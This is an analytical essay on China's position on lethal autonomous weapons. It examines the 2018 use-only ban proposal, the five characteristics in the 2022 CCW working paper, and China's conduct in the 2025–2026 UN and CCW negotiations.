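Armies would still have good reason to buy autonomous drone swarms under such a rule, because they could legally fly them with an operator who approves each strike. The legal and illegal versions might differ by only one software setting. A laser designed to blind people, by contrast, has few other uses.

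### The case against

That setting is also the main objection to a rule that bans only use. An army that has developed, tested and stockpiled fully autonomous swarms can use them within hours of deciding to, and it will be most tempted when it is losing or when the enemy is jamming its radio links. Its opponents know this and will want the same weapons ready. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly banned the use of poison gas in war but not its production, and several countries built up large stocks. The ban still had some value, since the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War largely refrained from using gas on the battlefield, though fear of retaliation probably did as much as the treaty to restrain them. Governments eventually banned development, production and stockpiling too, in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

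A second weakness is that other countries could discover a breach only in war, and perhaps not even then. A blinding laser leaves characteristic injuries that a doctor can examine, but a drone strike leaves the same wreckage whether a person or a program picked the target. To prove a violation, investigators would need the operator's commands and the drone's records, most of which the attacker would have. Some delegates in April 2018 wanted weapons to be auditable after use, according to the chair's summary. A duty to keep such records would make a ban on use easier to enforce, unless a government refused to hand them over.

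Pytlak objects that a ban on use comes too late. States usually regulate weapons after seeing what they do, as they did with landmines, but in 2018 they could still prevent autonomous weapons from spreading. By the time anyone breaks a ban on use, companies have built the weapons, officers have planned around them, and the knowledge of how to make them is hard to eliminate. During the meeting's debate on options, one state did suggest a moratorium, which would have limited development, but the chair's summary does not name the state or record how others responded.

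Whether these objections are decisive depends on the realistic alternative to a use-only rule. A verified ban on development would be much better at preventing surprise, but an unverified one would share many of the same weaknesses, because a government could develop the weapons secretly and deny it. Even so, state television could hardly show a fully autonomous strike as a national achievement if the treaty prohibited building the weapon.

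### The air force's swarm competition

On the same day as the statement in Geneva, the Chinese air force released details of a drone swarm competition. Kania describes it as a challenge to evaluate progress in fully autonomous swarms and explore new ideas for fighting with them. Kania argues that the two announcements together illustrate that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

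That conclusion is sound, and the delegation had practically said so itself by excluding development from the ban. The timing of the two announcements adds little, since Kania does not claim that the air force and the diplomats coordinated them, and a competition must have taken months to prepare. "Fully autonomous" may also have meant different things in each. In a competition, it can mean that drones fly and cooperate without a pilot, which leaves open who chooses a target, if there is one. Delegates in Geneva were already worried about this. On 12 April, a Russian robotics professor pointed out how hard it is to find an operator for every weapon in a group, and delegates then asked how people could keep meaningful control over swarm tactics.

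More broadly, Kania interprets China's position as "strategic ambiguity". China could side with the campaigners and keep its military options open by supporting a ban in principle while defining the banned weapons very narrowly. Kania connects this with the PLA's concept of legal warfare, which uses law to restrict an opponent and claim the moral high ground. A ban might put more pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose governments have to answer to public opinion, than on China. As further evidence of a gap between diplomats and soldiers, Kania cites a 2011 PLA dictionary that defines an AI weapon as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Many such weapons would fall outside the diplomats' definition.

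Kania presents much of this as a possibility and also gives evidence on the other side. China has accepted arms control treaties that limited its own forces, according to research by the political scientist Iain Johnston. Kania also thinks it unlikely that the PLA would send fully autonomous weapons into battle, because the technology was still unreliable and because Chinese commanders, who like centralised control, hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. But Kania found less resistance in the PLA to putting a human on the loop, the arrangement that articles in PLA Daily later described. A ban limited to weapons that nobody can stop would restrict such an army very little.

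The Lieber Institute similarly judges that China's later position allows Beijing to voice humanitarian principles while leaving room for supervised autonomous weapons. Chinese delegations describe the position as a balance between those principles and legitimate security needs.

China still offered more than the other major military powers. Wareham records that at the April meeting the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new international law. China was therefore the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to call for a treaty. If the others had agreed to its proposal, all five would have accepted a legal limit on use that none had at the time.

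They were never likely to agree, and in the CCW a single objection is enough to block a protocol. China could therefore make its offer without much risk of having to honour it, which fits Kania's interpretation. But a government that sincerely wanted a limited treaty might have made the same offer. China's sincerity would have shown in how hard it pushed for negotiations afterwards. Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument in August 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). China did not co-sponsor the proposal, though neither did most of the other countries on the campaigners' list.

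## The 2022 working paper: which autonomous weapons China would prohibit

In July 2022, China told the GGE which autonomous weapons it thought states should prohibit and which they should only regulate, in a three-page *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6). China would prohibit weapons with five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing and evolution. In 2018, it had used nearly the same list to define LAWS as a whole. In 2022, it applied the list only to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and added a second class of "acceptable" ones. The main dispute about the paper is whether a weapon needs all five characteristics before the ban applies.

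### The position paper of December 2021

Seven months earlier, China had submitted a broader paper on military AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which opened on 13 December 2021. According to Xinhua, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper the country's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI, and the first of its kind under the CCW.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021), in its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*, covered subjects from arms races to the training of operators, but did not list the five characteristics or propose a ban on any weapon. Its main demand on control was that weapons "must be under human control", with "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. A government that tried and failed to build a reliable stop command would still have made the required effort. The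 2022 paper dropped this qualification, so a weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time.

The ministry also wanted people to bear final responsibility for what weapons do, and asked states to set up ways of holding those people accountable. It did not specify whether the operator, the commander or the developer should be responsible.

### The five characteristics

China defines each characteristic in a sentence and names no weapon that has it.

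A weapon has the characteristic of *lethality* if its payload and means are sufficient to kill. A drone with an explosive warhead has this characteristic, unlike one that carries only a jammer. The boundary is not always clear, because almost anything can kill. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a household hammer, whose lethality depends on how someone uses it, and recommends the phrase "designed to be lethal". China partly avoids the problem by referring to the payload. But a drone with a small charge for destroying radar antennas could kill a technician nearby, and China does not explain whether such a charge is "sufficient".

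*Autonomy* means that no person intervenes in or controls what the weapon does "during the entire process of executing a task". A loitering munition meets this definition if it searches an area, picks a vehicle and dives on it without anyone's involvement, but a remotely piloted drone does not. Because the definition covers the "entire" process, a weapon falls outside it if an operator steps in even once, for example to approve the target. Giving the weapon its task probably does not count as intervention, because China elsewhere in the paper describes autonomy as a way to accomplish missions that people assign.

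*Impossibility of termination* means that nobody can end the operation once it has started. This is true of an artillery shell once it is fired, but not of a cruise missile that its crew can abort. A drone that obeys a stop command only while its radio link works is harder to classify, because China does not address whether the command still counts as a way to terminate if jamming can block it.

*Indiscriminate killing* means that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". An anti-personnel landmine comes close, because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. A missile that homes in on only one type of radar signal does not fit the definition. Neither does a drone that mistakes one civilian lorry in five for a military one, because it makes errors but does not attack regardless of the target. The laws of war already forbid attacks with weapons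 that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target, so this part of the definition mostly describes weapons that armies may not lawfully use.

*Evolution* means that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". A drone trained to recognise tanks would have this characteristic if it taught itself during a war to hunt fuel lorries, but not if its developers had frozen its software before delivery. A drone that only got better at recognising tanks in snow would probably also lack it, because its developers would expect that improvement. But China does not specify whose expectations count, and a change that the developers foresaw could still surprise the operator. China acknowledges part of this difficulty by asking for more specific criteria for both autonomy and evolution.

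Other governments have used some of the same ideas. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The Dutch definition, from 2017, likewise covers attacks that nobody can stop after launch. France said in 2016 that LAWS would probably be able to learn on their own, and that such weapons did not yet exist. Neither country required the weapon to kill indiscriminately. The International Committee of the Red Cross used a much broader definition, which covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

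### What makes an autonomous weapon acceptable

Under the 2022 paper, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must be "always under human control", meaning that people can use it safely and reliably and suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the basic principles of the laws of war, including distinction, proportionality and precaution.

None of these conditions requires a person to approve an attack. A weapon could choose its own targets and still meet them if a supervisor could always stop it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum who analysed the paper for the Lieber Institute, also thinks China's approach fits this kind of supervision better than human approval of every targeting decision.

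Some Chinese experts have described a stricter form of control. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, includes the phrase "meaningful human control". The working group understands it to mean that people confirm critical points of a mission, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike. This would put a human in the loop. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong wanted commanders to confirm "key events", but their PLA Daily article left open whether a strike was one. Under the working group's definition, it would be. But the group notes that the phrase is not an official military term, and its glossary does not bind the PLA.

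China supports "tiered and categorized regulation" of acceptable weapons, which would presumably mean stricter rules for riskier ones. Each country would choose its own measures according to its national situation. China suggests that governments exchange experience through case studies and workshops, but does not propose inspections or a common test of human control. The Chinese government would therefore decide for itself whether a Chinese weapon was acceptable.

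China also argues that general bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences, because autonomy in one part of the "killing chain" need not cause indiscriminate harm. It says reconnaissance drones, for example, can be highly autonomous without raising humanitarian concerns because their autonomy plays no part in that chain. Two paragraphs later, however, it counts "observation", the job of reconnaissance drones, as part of the chain. If a drone's software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, an officer who trusts its report may order a strike on the bus.

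### All five characteristics or only some

Mako reads the five characteristics as cumulative, so the ban covers only weapons that are lethal, autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and evolving. On this reading, a manufacturer could exempt a weapon from the ban by freezing its software so that it no longer evolves, although the people it attacked would be no safer.

China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to" these five, which could mean two things. The five may be examples, in which case the class is larger because states could also find a weapon unacceptable for other reasons. Or they may be requirements that states can add to. Adding a sixth would make the class smaller, because a weapon would have to meet all six. The CISS glossary's wording, that unacceptable systems "should meet, but not be limited to" the five, fits the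 second reading better.

The phrase can hardly mean that any one characteristic is enough to prohibit a weapon. That reading would prohibit rifles, because they are lethal and a bullet can't be stopped once fired, but China states in the same paper that the CCW is not intended to prohibit all conventional weapons.

The best evidence for the cumulative reading is in the paper's next paragraph, where China proposes a legal instrument to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics". China proposes no ban on weapons with only four, and its warning against general prohibitions suggests that it does not want one, although the proposal does not rule out banning other weapons. Mako is therefore right about what China has offered to prohibit, but it is less certain that China regards every other weapon as tolerable.

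China (2022) marked the English version it circulated in July as an unofficial translation, so fine distinctions in its wording should not carry too much weight. Still, "include but not limited to" was probably not a mistake, because the 2018 definition, as Taddeo and Blanchard quote it, contains almost the same words.

The cumulative reading also leaves a gap between the two classes, as these imaginary weapons illustrate.

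| Imaginary weapon | Under the proposed ban? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| It hunts people by itself, attacks anyone, teaches itself unforeseen ways to kill, and nobody can stop it | Yes | No |
| The same weapon, but with fixed software | No, because it lacks evolution | No, because nobody can suspend it and it attacks civilians |
| It attacks only military vehicles and has fixed software, but nobody can stop it after launch | No, because it lacks indiscriminate killing and evolution | No, because nobody can suspend it |
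| It attacks only military vehicles, and a supervisor can stop it at any time | No, because it lacks several characteristics | Yes, if it also meets China's other conditions |

The second and third weapons are neither acceptable nor covered by the proposed ban. Negotiators could cover them by prohibiting every autonomous weapon that fails the test for acceptable ones. Such a ban would include far more weapons, some of which armies might want, and China does not propose it in the paper.

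### Whether the ban would cover development

In 2018, Chinese diplomats called for a ban only on the use of fully autonomous weapons. In the 2022 paper, China writes of prohibiting "such weapons systems" without limiting the ban to their use, so it could also cover developing and producing them.

The 2022 working paper again recommends following the protocol on blinding lasers, which leaves research and production legal. This suggests that China still does not support a ban on development. If it had changed its position since 2018, it would probably have announced such a large concession more clearly.

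China does ask countries to "enhance self-restraint on research and development activities". But this request comes after the proposal for a ban, in the passage on regulating acceptable weapons, so it may not cover the weapons China would prohibit. It also lets each government decide how much restraint is enough. A government that wanted a treaty to outlaw the development of certain weapons would have little reason to ask only for self-restraint. China made nearly the same request in 2021 about military AI in general.

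In the 2021 paper, the foreign ministry wanted human control, restraint in research and a "universal international regime", but it did not propose that the regime should ban development. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, go beyond the text when they cite it as evidence that China supports a global agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that people cannot suspend.

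The same researchers found no publicly accessible Chinese law against developing autonomous weapons. At the GGE meetings they attended, they saw no clear sense of urgency in the Chinese delegation about a binding treaty. The 2022 wording would allow China to accept a ban on development later but does not commit it to one.

### A ban on weapons that nobody would build

In March 2026, Mako criticised China for drawing "a remarkably narrow line". By requiring all five characteristics, China would not prohibit a wide range of autonomous weapons, including many it is developing. According to a comment under *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the rule would not apply to anything people would try to build, short of a superintelligence.

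There is a good military reason to think so. Officers have little use for a weapon that nobody can call off, that might attack their own troops, and that changes in ways its makers did not foresee, so a government gives up almost nothing by promising never to use one.

Mako is concerned that weapons outside the ban could still break the laws of war, for example by failing to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded area. China could reply that such weapons would not be acceptable either, since acceptable weapons must comply with those laws. But someone has to check that weapons comply, and China reveals very little about how it reviews its weapons.

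In a follow-up article, the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), Mako looked at whether Chinese manufacturers build legal safeguards into their weapons from the start. Mako found little public evidence that the designers of exported armed drones had included abort functions or automatic ways of telling targets apart. An abort function matters because, under China's own paper, a weapon that people cannot suspend is unacceptable. However, the industry is so secretive that a lack of public documents is only weak evidence that the safeguards are missing. Mako also describes the exported drones as mainly remotely piloted, so their crews can presumably break off an attack.

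Chinese delegates dispute that the definition is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed members of the delegation to the GGE for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. According to the passage reproduced in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates thought that rapid progress could soon lead to weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

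The delegates have a point about timing. States banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and a ban is harder to agree on once a weapon is common. But their prediction concerns only human oversight. It would come true if a weapon operated with no oversight, yet the ban would not apply to that weapon if it attacked only tanks and ran fixed software. Their reply would be much stronger if China wanted to prohibit every lethal weapon that is autonomous and impossible to stop.

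Weapons have since developed partly as the delegates expected. In an interview with Radboud University, Qiao-Franco described a munition that can track down a target, circle it and decide when to strike. Such a munition need not be indiscriminate or evolve, and its operator may be able to call it off.

Taddeo and Blanchard object more generally to bans on hypothetical weapons. They concede that early regulation can put the law ahead of the technology, but argue that definitions built around future machines draw attention away from existing weapons and let governments support a ban that does not restrict what they are developing. They direct this objection at Britain and France as well as China. All three define the problem as a future one, though Britain and France did not offer a treaty on that basis.

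### Competing ideas of human control in China

Qiao-Franco and Bode ask why China supports a ban but defines the banned weapons so narrowly. They find that the Chinese understanding of human-machine interaction contains "many shades of grey", and trace these to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. In their view, these practices, meaning what people in each area regularly do, create ideas about how much human control is normal, and those ideas influence China's position in conflicting ways.

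The study by Bode, Qiao-Franco and colleagues gives examples of these pressures. Chinese industrial plans encourage rapid automation, and the government wants to lead the world in AI. It also calls for keeping the technology under human control in its ethics guidelines for civilian AI, such as the 2019 governance principles. Arms manufacturers offer loitering munitions such as the CH-901 and WS-43, which can reportedly fly autonomously and identify targets, while diplomats speak in favour of a ban. Engineers, officers and diplomats could all sincerely support "human control" but mean different things by it.

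How weapons are designed and used can also change how much human control governments regard as enough, without any public decision. Bode and colleagues point to air-defence systems, whose operators often have only a short time to veto an attack. They argue that decades of designing and using such systems have made this reduced role seem normal. The same could happen with the weapons China classes as acceptable, because the 2022 paper does not specify how much an operator must know or how long the operator must have to intervene. The people who design and use the weapons will largely settle both questions.

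Kania, by contrast, explains the ambiguity in China's position as deliberate, a way to preserve its military options. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) come closer to her view in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, which maps the Chinese debate and finds that ambiguity serves to balance international cooperation with national security. They also identify "Party-led human control" as a defining principle, so some Chinese authors may care more about the Communist Party's authority over the army than about an operator's authority over a weapon.

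The two explanations are compatible, and the available evidence does not clearly favour either. Mako reports that China kept the five-part threshold unchanged through the GGE's 2025 sessions. China may have done so because the ambiguity was deliberate, or because the definition was a compromise between ministries that none of them wanted to reopen.

Bode and colleagues think that China worries less about machines escaping human control than about stronger states using autonomous weapons against it, and that it sees a ban as a way to restrain the United States. In the 2021 paper, the foreign ministry warned against using military AI "to start a war or pursue hegemony", which supports this view. But the five characteristics are poorly suited to that purpose, because an American weapon that chose its own targets would be outside the ban if its software did not change or its operator could stop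 it. If China does want to restrain the United States, it has so far given more weight to avoiding limits on its own weapons.

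## China in the UN negotiations of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Chinese diplomats told the United Nations that China supported negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". Over the next thirteen months, China abstained on a General Assembly resolution about these weapons, joined the consensus on weakened draft rules, and reportedly showed willingness to accept a new protocol that Russia blocked at a conference. Reporters and campaigners who followed the talks wrote far more about American and Russian diplomats than about Chinese ones, so China's part in the drafting is harder to reconstruct than its public position.

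### The condition attached to a treaty

The phrase about mature conditions comes from the *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), a speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and delivered to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The delegation said states should seek consensus on how to characterise the weapons and on the scope of the regulation before any treaty negotiations.

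This condition is reasonable because negotiators can hardly ban a class of weapons without agreeing on what belongs to it. Some states would include any weapon that picks its own targets, while China requires five characteristics at once. But China did not explain who would decide that the conditions were mature. A government that wanted to postpone a treaty could insist on a definition that few others accept and then cite the disagreement as a reason to wait. The speech does not show that China intended this, but it left China free to decide when its support for a treaty would take effect.

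The delegation also repeated China's earlier request for restraint in developing AI weapons.

### Later statements without a treaty

A month later, in a working paper (WP.15) for the CCW's annual meeting, China (2025) called the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons and hoped that the GGE would make substantive progress as soon as possible. The paper does not mention a binding treaty. It does not demand human control either, although it refers to an earlier position paper that does.

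The omission from WP.15 is weak evidence of a change in policy. The paper covers the whole convention, gives more detail on clearing landmines than on AI, and discusses autonomous weapons in only part of one paragraph. In April 2018, China similarly left a binding protocol out of a position paper, then called for one a few days later.

At about the same time, China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Its section on military AI lists drone swarms among the developments that have raised international concern, but does not mention Chinese ones. The section calls for people to bear ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

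That stated purpose is narrower than it may appear. If a commander authorises a swarm to destroy every missile launcher in an area and the software mistakes a bus for a launcher, the swarm has arguably stayed within its orders. Control that only prevents unauthorised actions protects the commander's authority more than it protects the passengers on the bus. The white paper separately requires military AI to comply with international humanitarian law, which protects the passengers.

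The same white paper is much firmer about weapons in space, where it asks for binding law without conditions. It calls a binding instrument "the fundamental solution" and notes that China and Russia submitted a draft treaty in 2008 and updated it in 2014. On cyberspace, it encourages new legal instruments "when condition permits", which resembles the condition for a treaty on autonomous weapons. On military AI, it supports a "governance framework based on broad consensus", which could mean a treaty or voluntary principles.

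Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, addressed the First Committee on 8 October 2026. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), Sun named four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. "Differentiated regulation" resembles the tiered rules in China's 2022 working paper. Sun also urged countries not to seek "absolute military superiority" through AI. The newspaper's summary does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the speech covered many other subjects and the reporter may have left it out.

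None of these texts includes China's demand from 2021 and 2022 that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. "Human control" is a much looser requirement, because a government can say it controls a swarm whose area and target type it set before launch, even if nobody can call the swarm back. China may well still hold the stricter view, since diplomats often shorten their position in general speeches.

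### Two votes in the General Assembly

In November 2025, days after the Chinese delegation's speech, 156 states in the General Assembly's First Committee voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. China abstained, which did not block the resolution because a majority can pass one. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

The speech suggests two possible reasons for the abstention. China wanted agreement on a definition first, and it regarded the CCW as the right forum. China can block any text in the CCW, whereas the General Assembly could start treaty talks without its consent, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A state that accepts a treaty in principle but wants a veto over its contents would have reason to abstain. This is an inference from China's general position; China did not explain its vote this way.

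The majority grew to 163 states in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total does not show whether China was among them or among the other 30 of the UN's 193 members, which voted against, abstained or did not vote.

### The rolling text

While the General Assembly voted on resolutions, the GGE worked on possible rules. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the first version of the rolling text in 2024 and revised it repeatedly. Under the drafts' two-tier approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law and regulate all others.

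China's 2022 paper has a similar structure, with "unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons, but it defines the categories differently. For example, the rolling text would prohibit a weapon that runs fixed software and attacks soldiers and civilians alike, because no army could use it lawfully. China's proposed ban would not apply to this weapon because it does not evolve.

The definition of lethal autonomous weapons was among the most disputed parts of the text. At the GGE's March session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explained how the December 2025 draft had changed it. The draft replaced "user" with "operator". It also restored the word "identify" alongside "select" and "engage", because several delegations argued that identifying a target and selecting it are separate phases.

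The same distinction matters in the Atlas demonstration, where the software recognised a command vehicle but nobody explained who had decided to attack it. Adding a step can also narrow the definition. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets by itself to meet the definition, a drone would fall outside it when a person confirms that three objects are military vehicles and the software chooses which one to destroy.

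For weapons that states would not prohibit, the drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", meaning that the amount of human involvement would depend on the situation. A warship's crew on the open sea might let a defence system fire at incoming missiles by itself for a few minutes, while an operator attacking vehicles in a town might have to check each vehicle. This flexibility is sensible, because a single rule would be too strict at sea or too lax in the town. But the wording also leaves each government a great deal of room to decide what a context requires.

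"Judgment" and "control" are different requirements. A commander may carefully judge an attack lawful before launch and then lose control of the weapon when the radio link fails. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the drafts, which included both requirements, went further than American policy. In 2018 China had dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague, and the new phrase is vague in much the same way.

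The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised it a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements included a characterisation of the weapons and a requirement for human judgement and control.

China had therefore accepted a common characterisation, after keeping to its own five-part definition throughout the 2025 sessions. This formally met part of the condition it had set in October 2025. However, the GGE recommended that states endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so China can still return to its own definition when states start drafting a ban.

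### How active China was

By the start of the GGE's final session, 76 states supported negotiations on the basis of the rolling text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The number had risen from 46 at the end of 2025, mainly because 26 more countries declared support in March 2026, some through a statement by the African Group.

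In its statements of late 2025, China welcomed the GGE's work but did not call the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and it wanted agreement on definition and scope first. China is probably not among the 76 unless its delegation went further at the GGE's 2026 sessions.

China also does not seem to have been among the most frequent speakers. Automated Decision Research recorded contributions from 49 countries at the March session. Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil each spoke ten times or more. The organisation says another 21 countries spoke at least five times, but names only 20 of them. China is not on either list, so it spoke fewer than five times unless it is the missing name. At the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more by the last morning.

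These counts are a poor measure of influence. They leave out informal consultations, where delegates did much of the drafting. In den Bosch held three rounds in August alone, according to the United Nations' transcript of the final session (2026). A delegation can also achieve a lot with one firm objection, or let others object on its behalf. China was interested enough in the talks to help pay for delegates from other countries to attend both 2026 sessions.

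### The clauses removed in September 2026

The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed from the text on the last day of the GGE's final session. It cited three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen. Tan (2026) summarised the report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The changes were made in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice as many people as most other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

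The deleted clauses had required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably. Predictability means a commander can foresee roughly what the weapon will do, including when it encounters something new, such as a vehicle with unfamiliar camouflage. Reliability means the weapon behaves as expected consistently. A weapon can have one without the other. A drone that misses one target in five, for example, is predictable if its crew knows the failure rate, but not very reliable. Another deleted clause asked states to take ethical considerations into account.

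The most important deletion for drone swarms was a clause on human review of AI-identified military targets before a strike. Under such a clause, someone would have had to examine the command vehicle that the Atlas software identified before a drone could hit it. A human on the loop would probably not have been enough.

According to In den Bosch, the final text still required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, which is part of what predictability means. But a person could understand what a swarm will probably do without checking what it is about to attack.

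Tan does not say what China did in the closed meeting. The Chinese delegation may have opposed the deletions but accepted them to save the report, welcomed them, or kept quiet while two other governments pushed for them. It had good reason to defend at least the clause on reliability. The 2022 paper classed a weapon as acceptable only if people could use it safely and reliably, and in October 2025 the delegation had told the First Committee that military AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable".

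Afterwards, at the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. China spoke next, welcoming the adoption of the report and praising the chair without expressing regret about the changes. This suggests that China could accept the weaker text, but the evidence is limited because its statement was only a few sentences long and Britain also welcomed the report without mentioning the deletions.

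China also told the meeting that it hoped the Review Conference would reach "a mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations". China was calling for negotiations about the GGE's next task, not for the treaty negotiations that Austria demanded.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Løvold recounts how the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was then weakened in stages. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday, the drafters tried a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room seem to have understood. They then proposed an only partly binding instrument that states would presume to be a protocol, and later dropped that presumption. Russia still would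 not accept the word "negotiate" or the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

The conference gave the GGE two more years to draft an instrument. The group will meet in March 2027 and again from August to September. According to Jurist, it is to recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework at the end of its work. The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported that the conference's president said the next stage would establish which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which states may regulate instead. The two-tier structure therefore remains the plan for the discussion, although the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions.

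China apparently did not block a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China among the states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". That would be consistent with China's position since October 2025. It would be a step forward if China meant that the conditions were now mature, but the summary does not quote the Chinese delegation.

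The description is also broad. It covers European and NATO states in general, yet the same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law. "Willingness" could mean anything from wanting a treaty to not objecting if everyone else agreed. China was not one of the seven countries that led the push for a treaty within a year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

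Løvold's account of the last night does not mention China. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to "big arms-producing nations like the US and Russia", which could include other countries but does not name China. Chinese diplomats probably neither blocked the treaty nor fought hard for it in public. They did not need to block it, because Russia already was. It is unknown whether China would have accepted a binding text if Russia had given way.

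According to Bot Mutiny, American officials said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had also discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week, in meetings outside the conference. The two governments could easily agree on that principle, since both already say that people should have a role in the use of force. They disagree about what that role requires and whether a treaty should specify it.

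### China compared with the United States and Russia

| | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| New binding law | Supports it "when the conditions are mature" | Prefers voluntary norms | Sees no convincing case for new limits |
| Human control | Weapons must be under human control | Requires appropriate human judgement in its own directive | Considers control important, but wants each state to choose its form |
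| September deletions | Role unknown; welcomed the final report | Pushed for them | Pushed for them; welcomed the final report |
| Review Conference | Reportedly willing to accept a protocol | Reluctant to accept a binding treaty, but sought consensus | Refused to "negotiate" |

China is closer to the treaty's supporters on the need for new law than Russia or the United States is. Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with humanitarian law, and the United States proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. China accepts that existing law needs an addition, but its proposed ban would cover few weapons that anyone is likely to build.

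China and Russia differ less on human control. Russia wants to leave "specific forms and methods" of control to each state. China's 2022 paper likewise lets governments choose their own measures for acceptable weapons. Under either approach, the government that builds a swarm decides how closely its operator must supervise it.

The United States resists a treaty but published its own rules in a 2023 directive. According to Tan, the directive contains several provisions similar to those that American diplomats helped remove in September, including ones on human judgement. The update that Trump ordered in June had not appeared by late September. China demands human control in international law but has not published a comparable directive for the PLA.

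## Would the demonstrated swarms fall under China's proposed ban?

The ban China proposed in 2022 does not clearly cover either of the swarms that Chinese state television showed in early 2026, or the software from the two universities. It would apply only to weapons with all five characteristics, and armies have good reason to avoid two of them, indiscriminate killing and evolution. But a swarm outside the ban can still fail China's own standard for an acceptable weapon, which is that people can suspend it at any time. Whether the Chinese swarms meet that standard depends largely on what they do after losing contact with their operator, which their developers have not disclosed.

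### Four cases and five characteristics

The January 2026 test and Atlas involved weapon systems. The Beihang work and HG-STR are research, so the table judges them only as software.

| | Lethality | Autonomy | Impossibility of termination | Indiscriminate killing | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 test | Met, as described: some drones attack | Unknown: no account of when the operator steps in | Unknown: no account of a recall order | Unknown: no target reported | Unknown: trained beforehand, but nothing on learning in service |
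| Atlas | Met: the drones can carry strike munitions, and one hit a vehicle | Unknown: the footage neither shows nor rules out approval | Unknown: no mention of a recall order | Not met: the task was to hit one of three targets, and the drone did | Unknown: no account of how the software learns |
| Beihang work (study) | Not met: software has no payload | Met in the published method: no step involves an operator | Unknown: no stop command described | Unknown: the game has no neutral aircraft to spare | Unknown: no account of learning in service |
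| HG-STR (study) | Not met: software has no payload | Met in simulation: the software assigns targets, and no operator is mentioned | Unknown: no stop command described | Unknown: no bystanders mentioned | Unknown: no account of learning after training |

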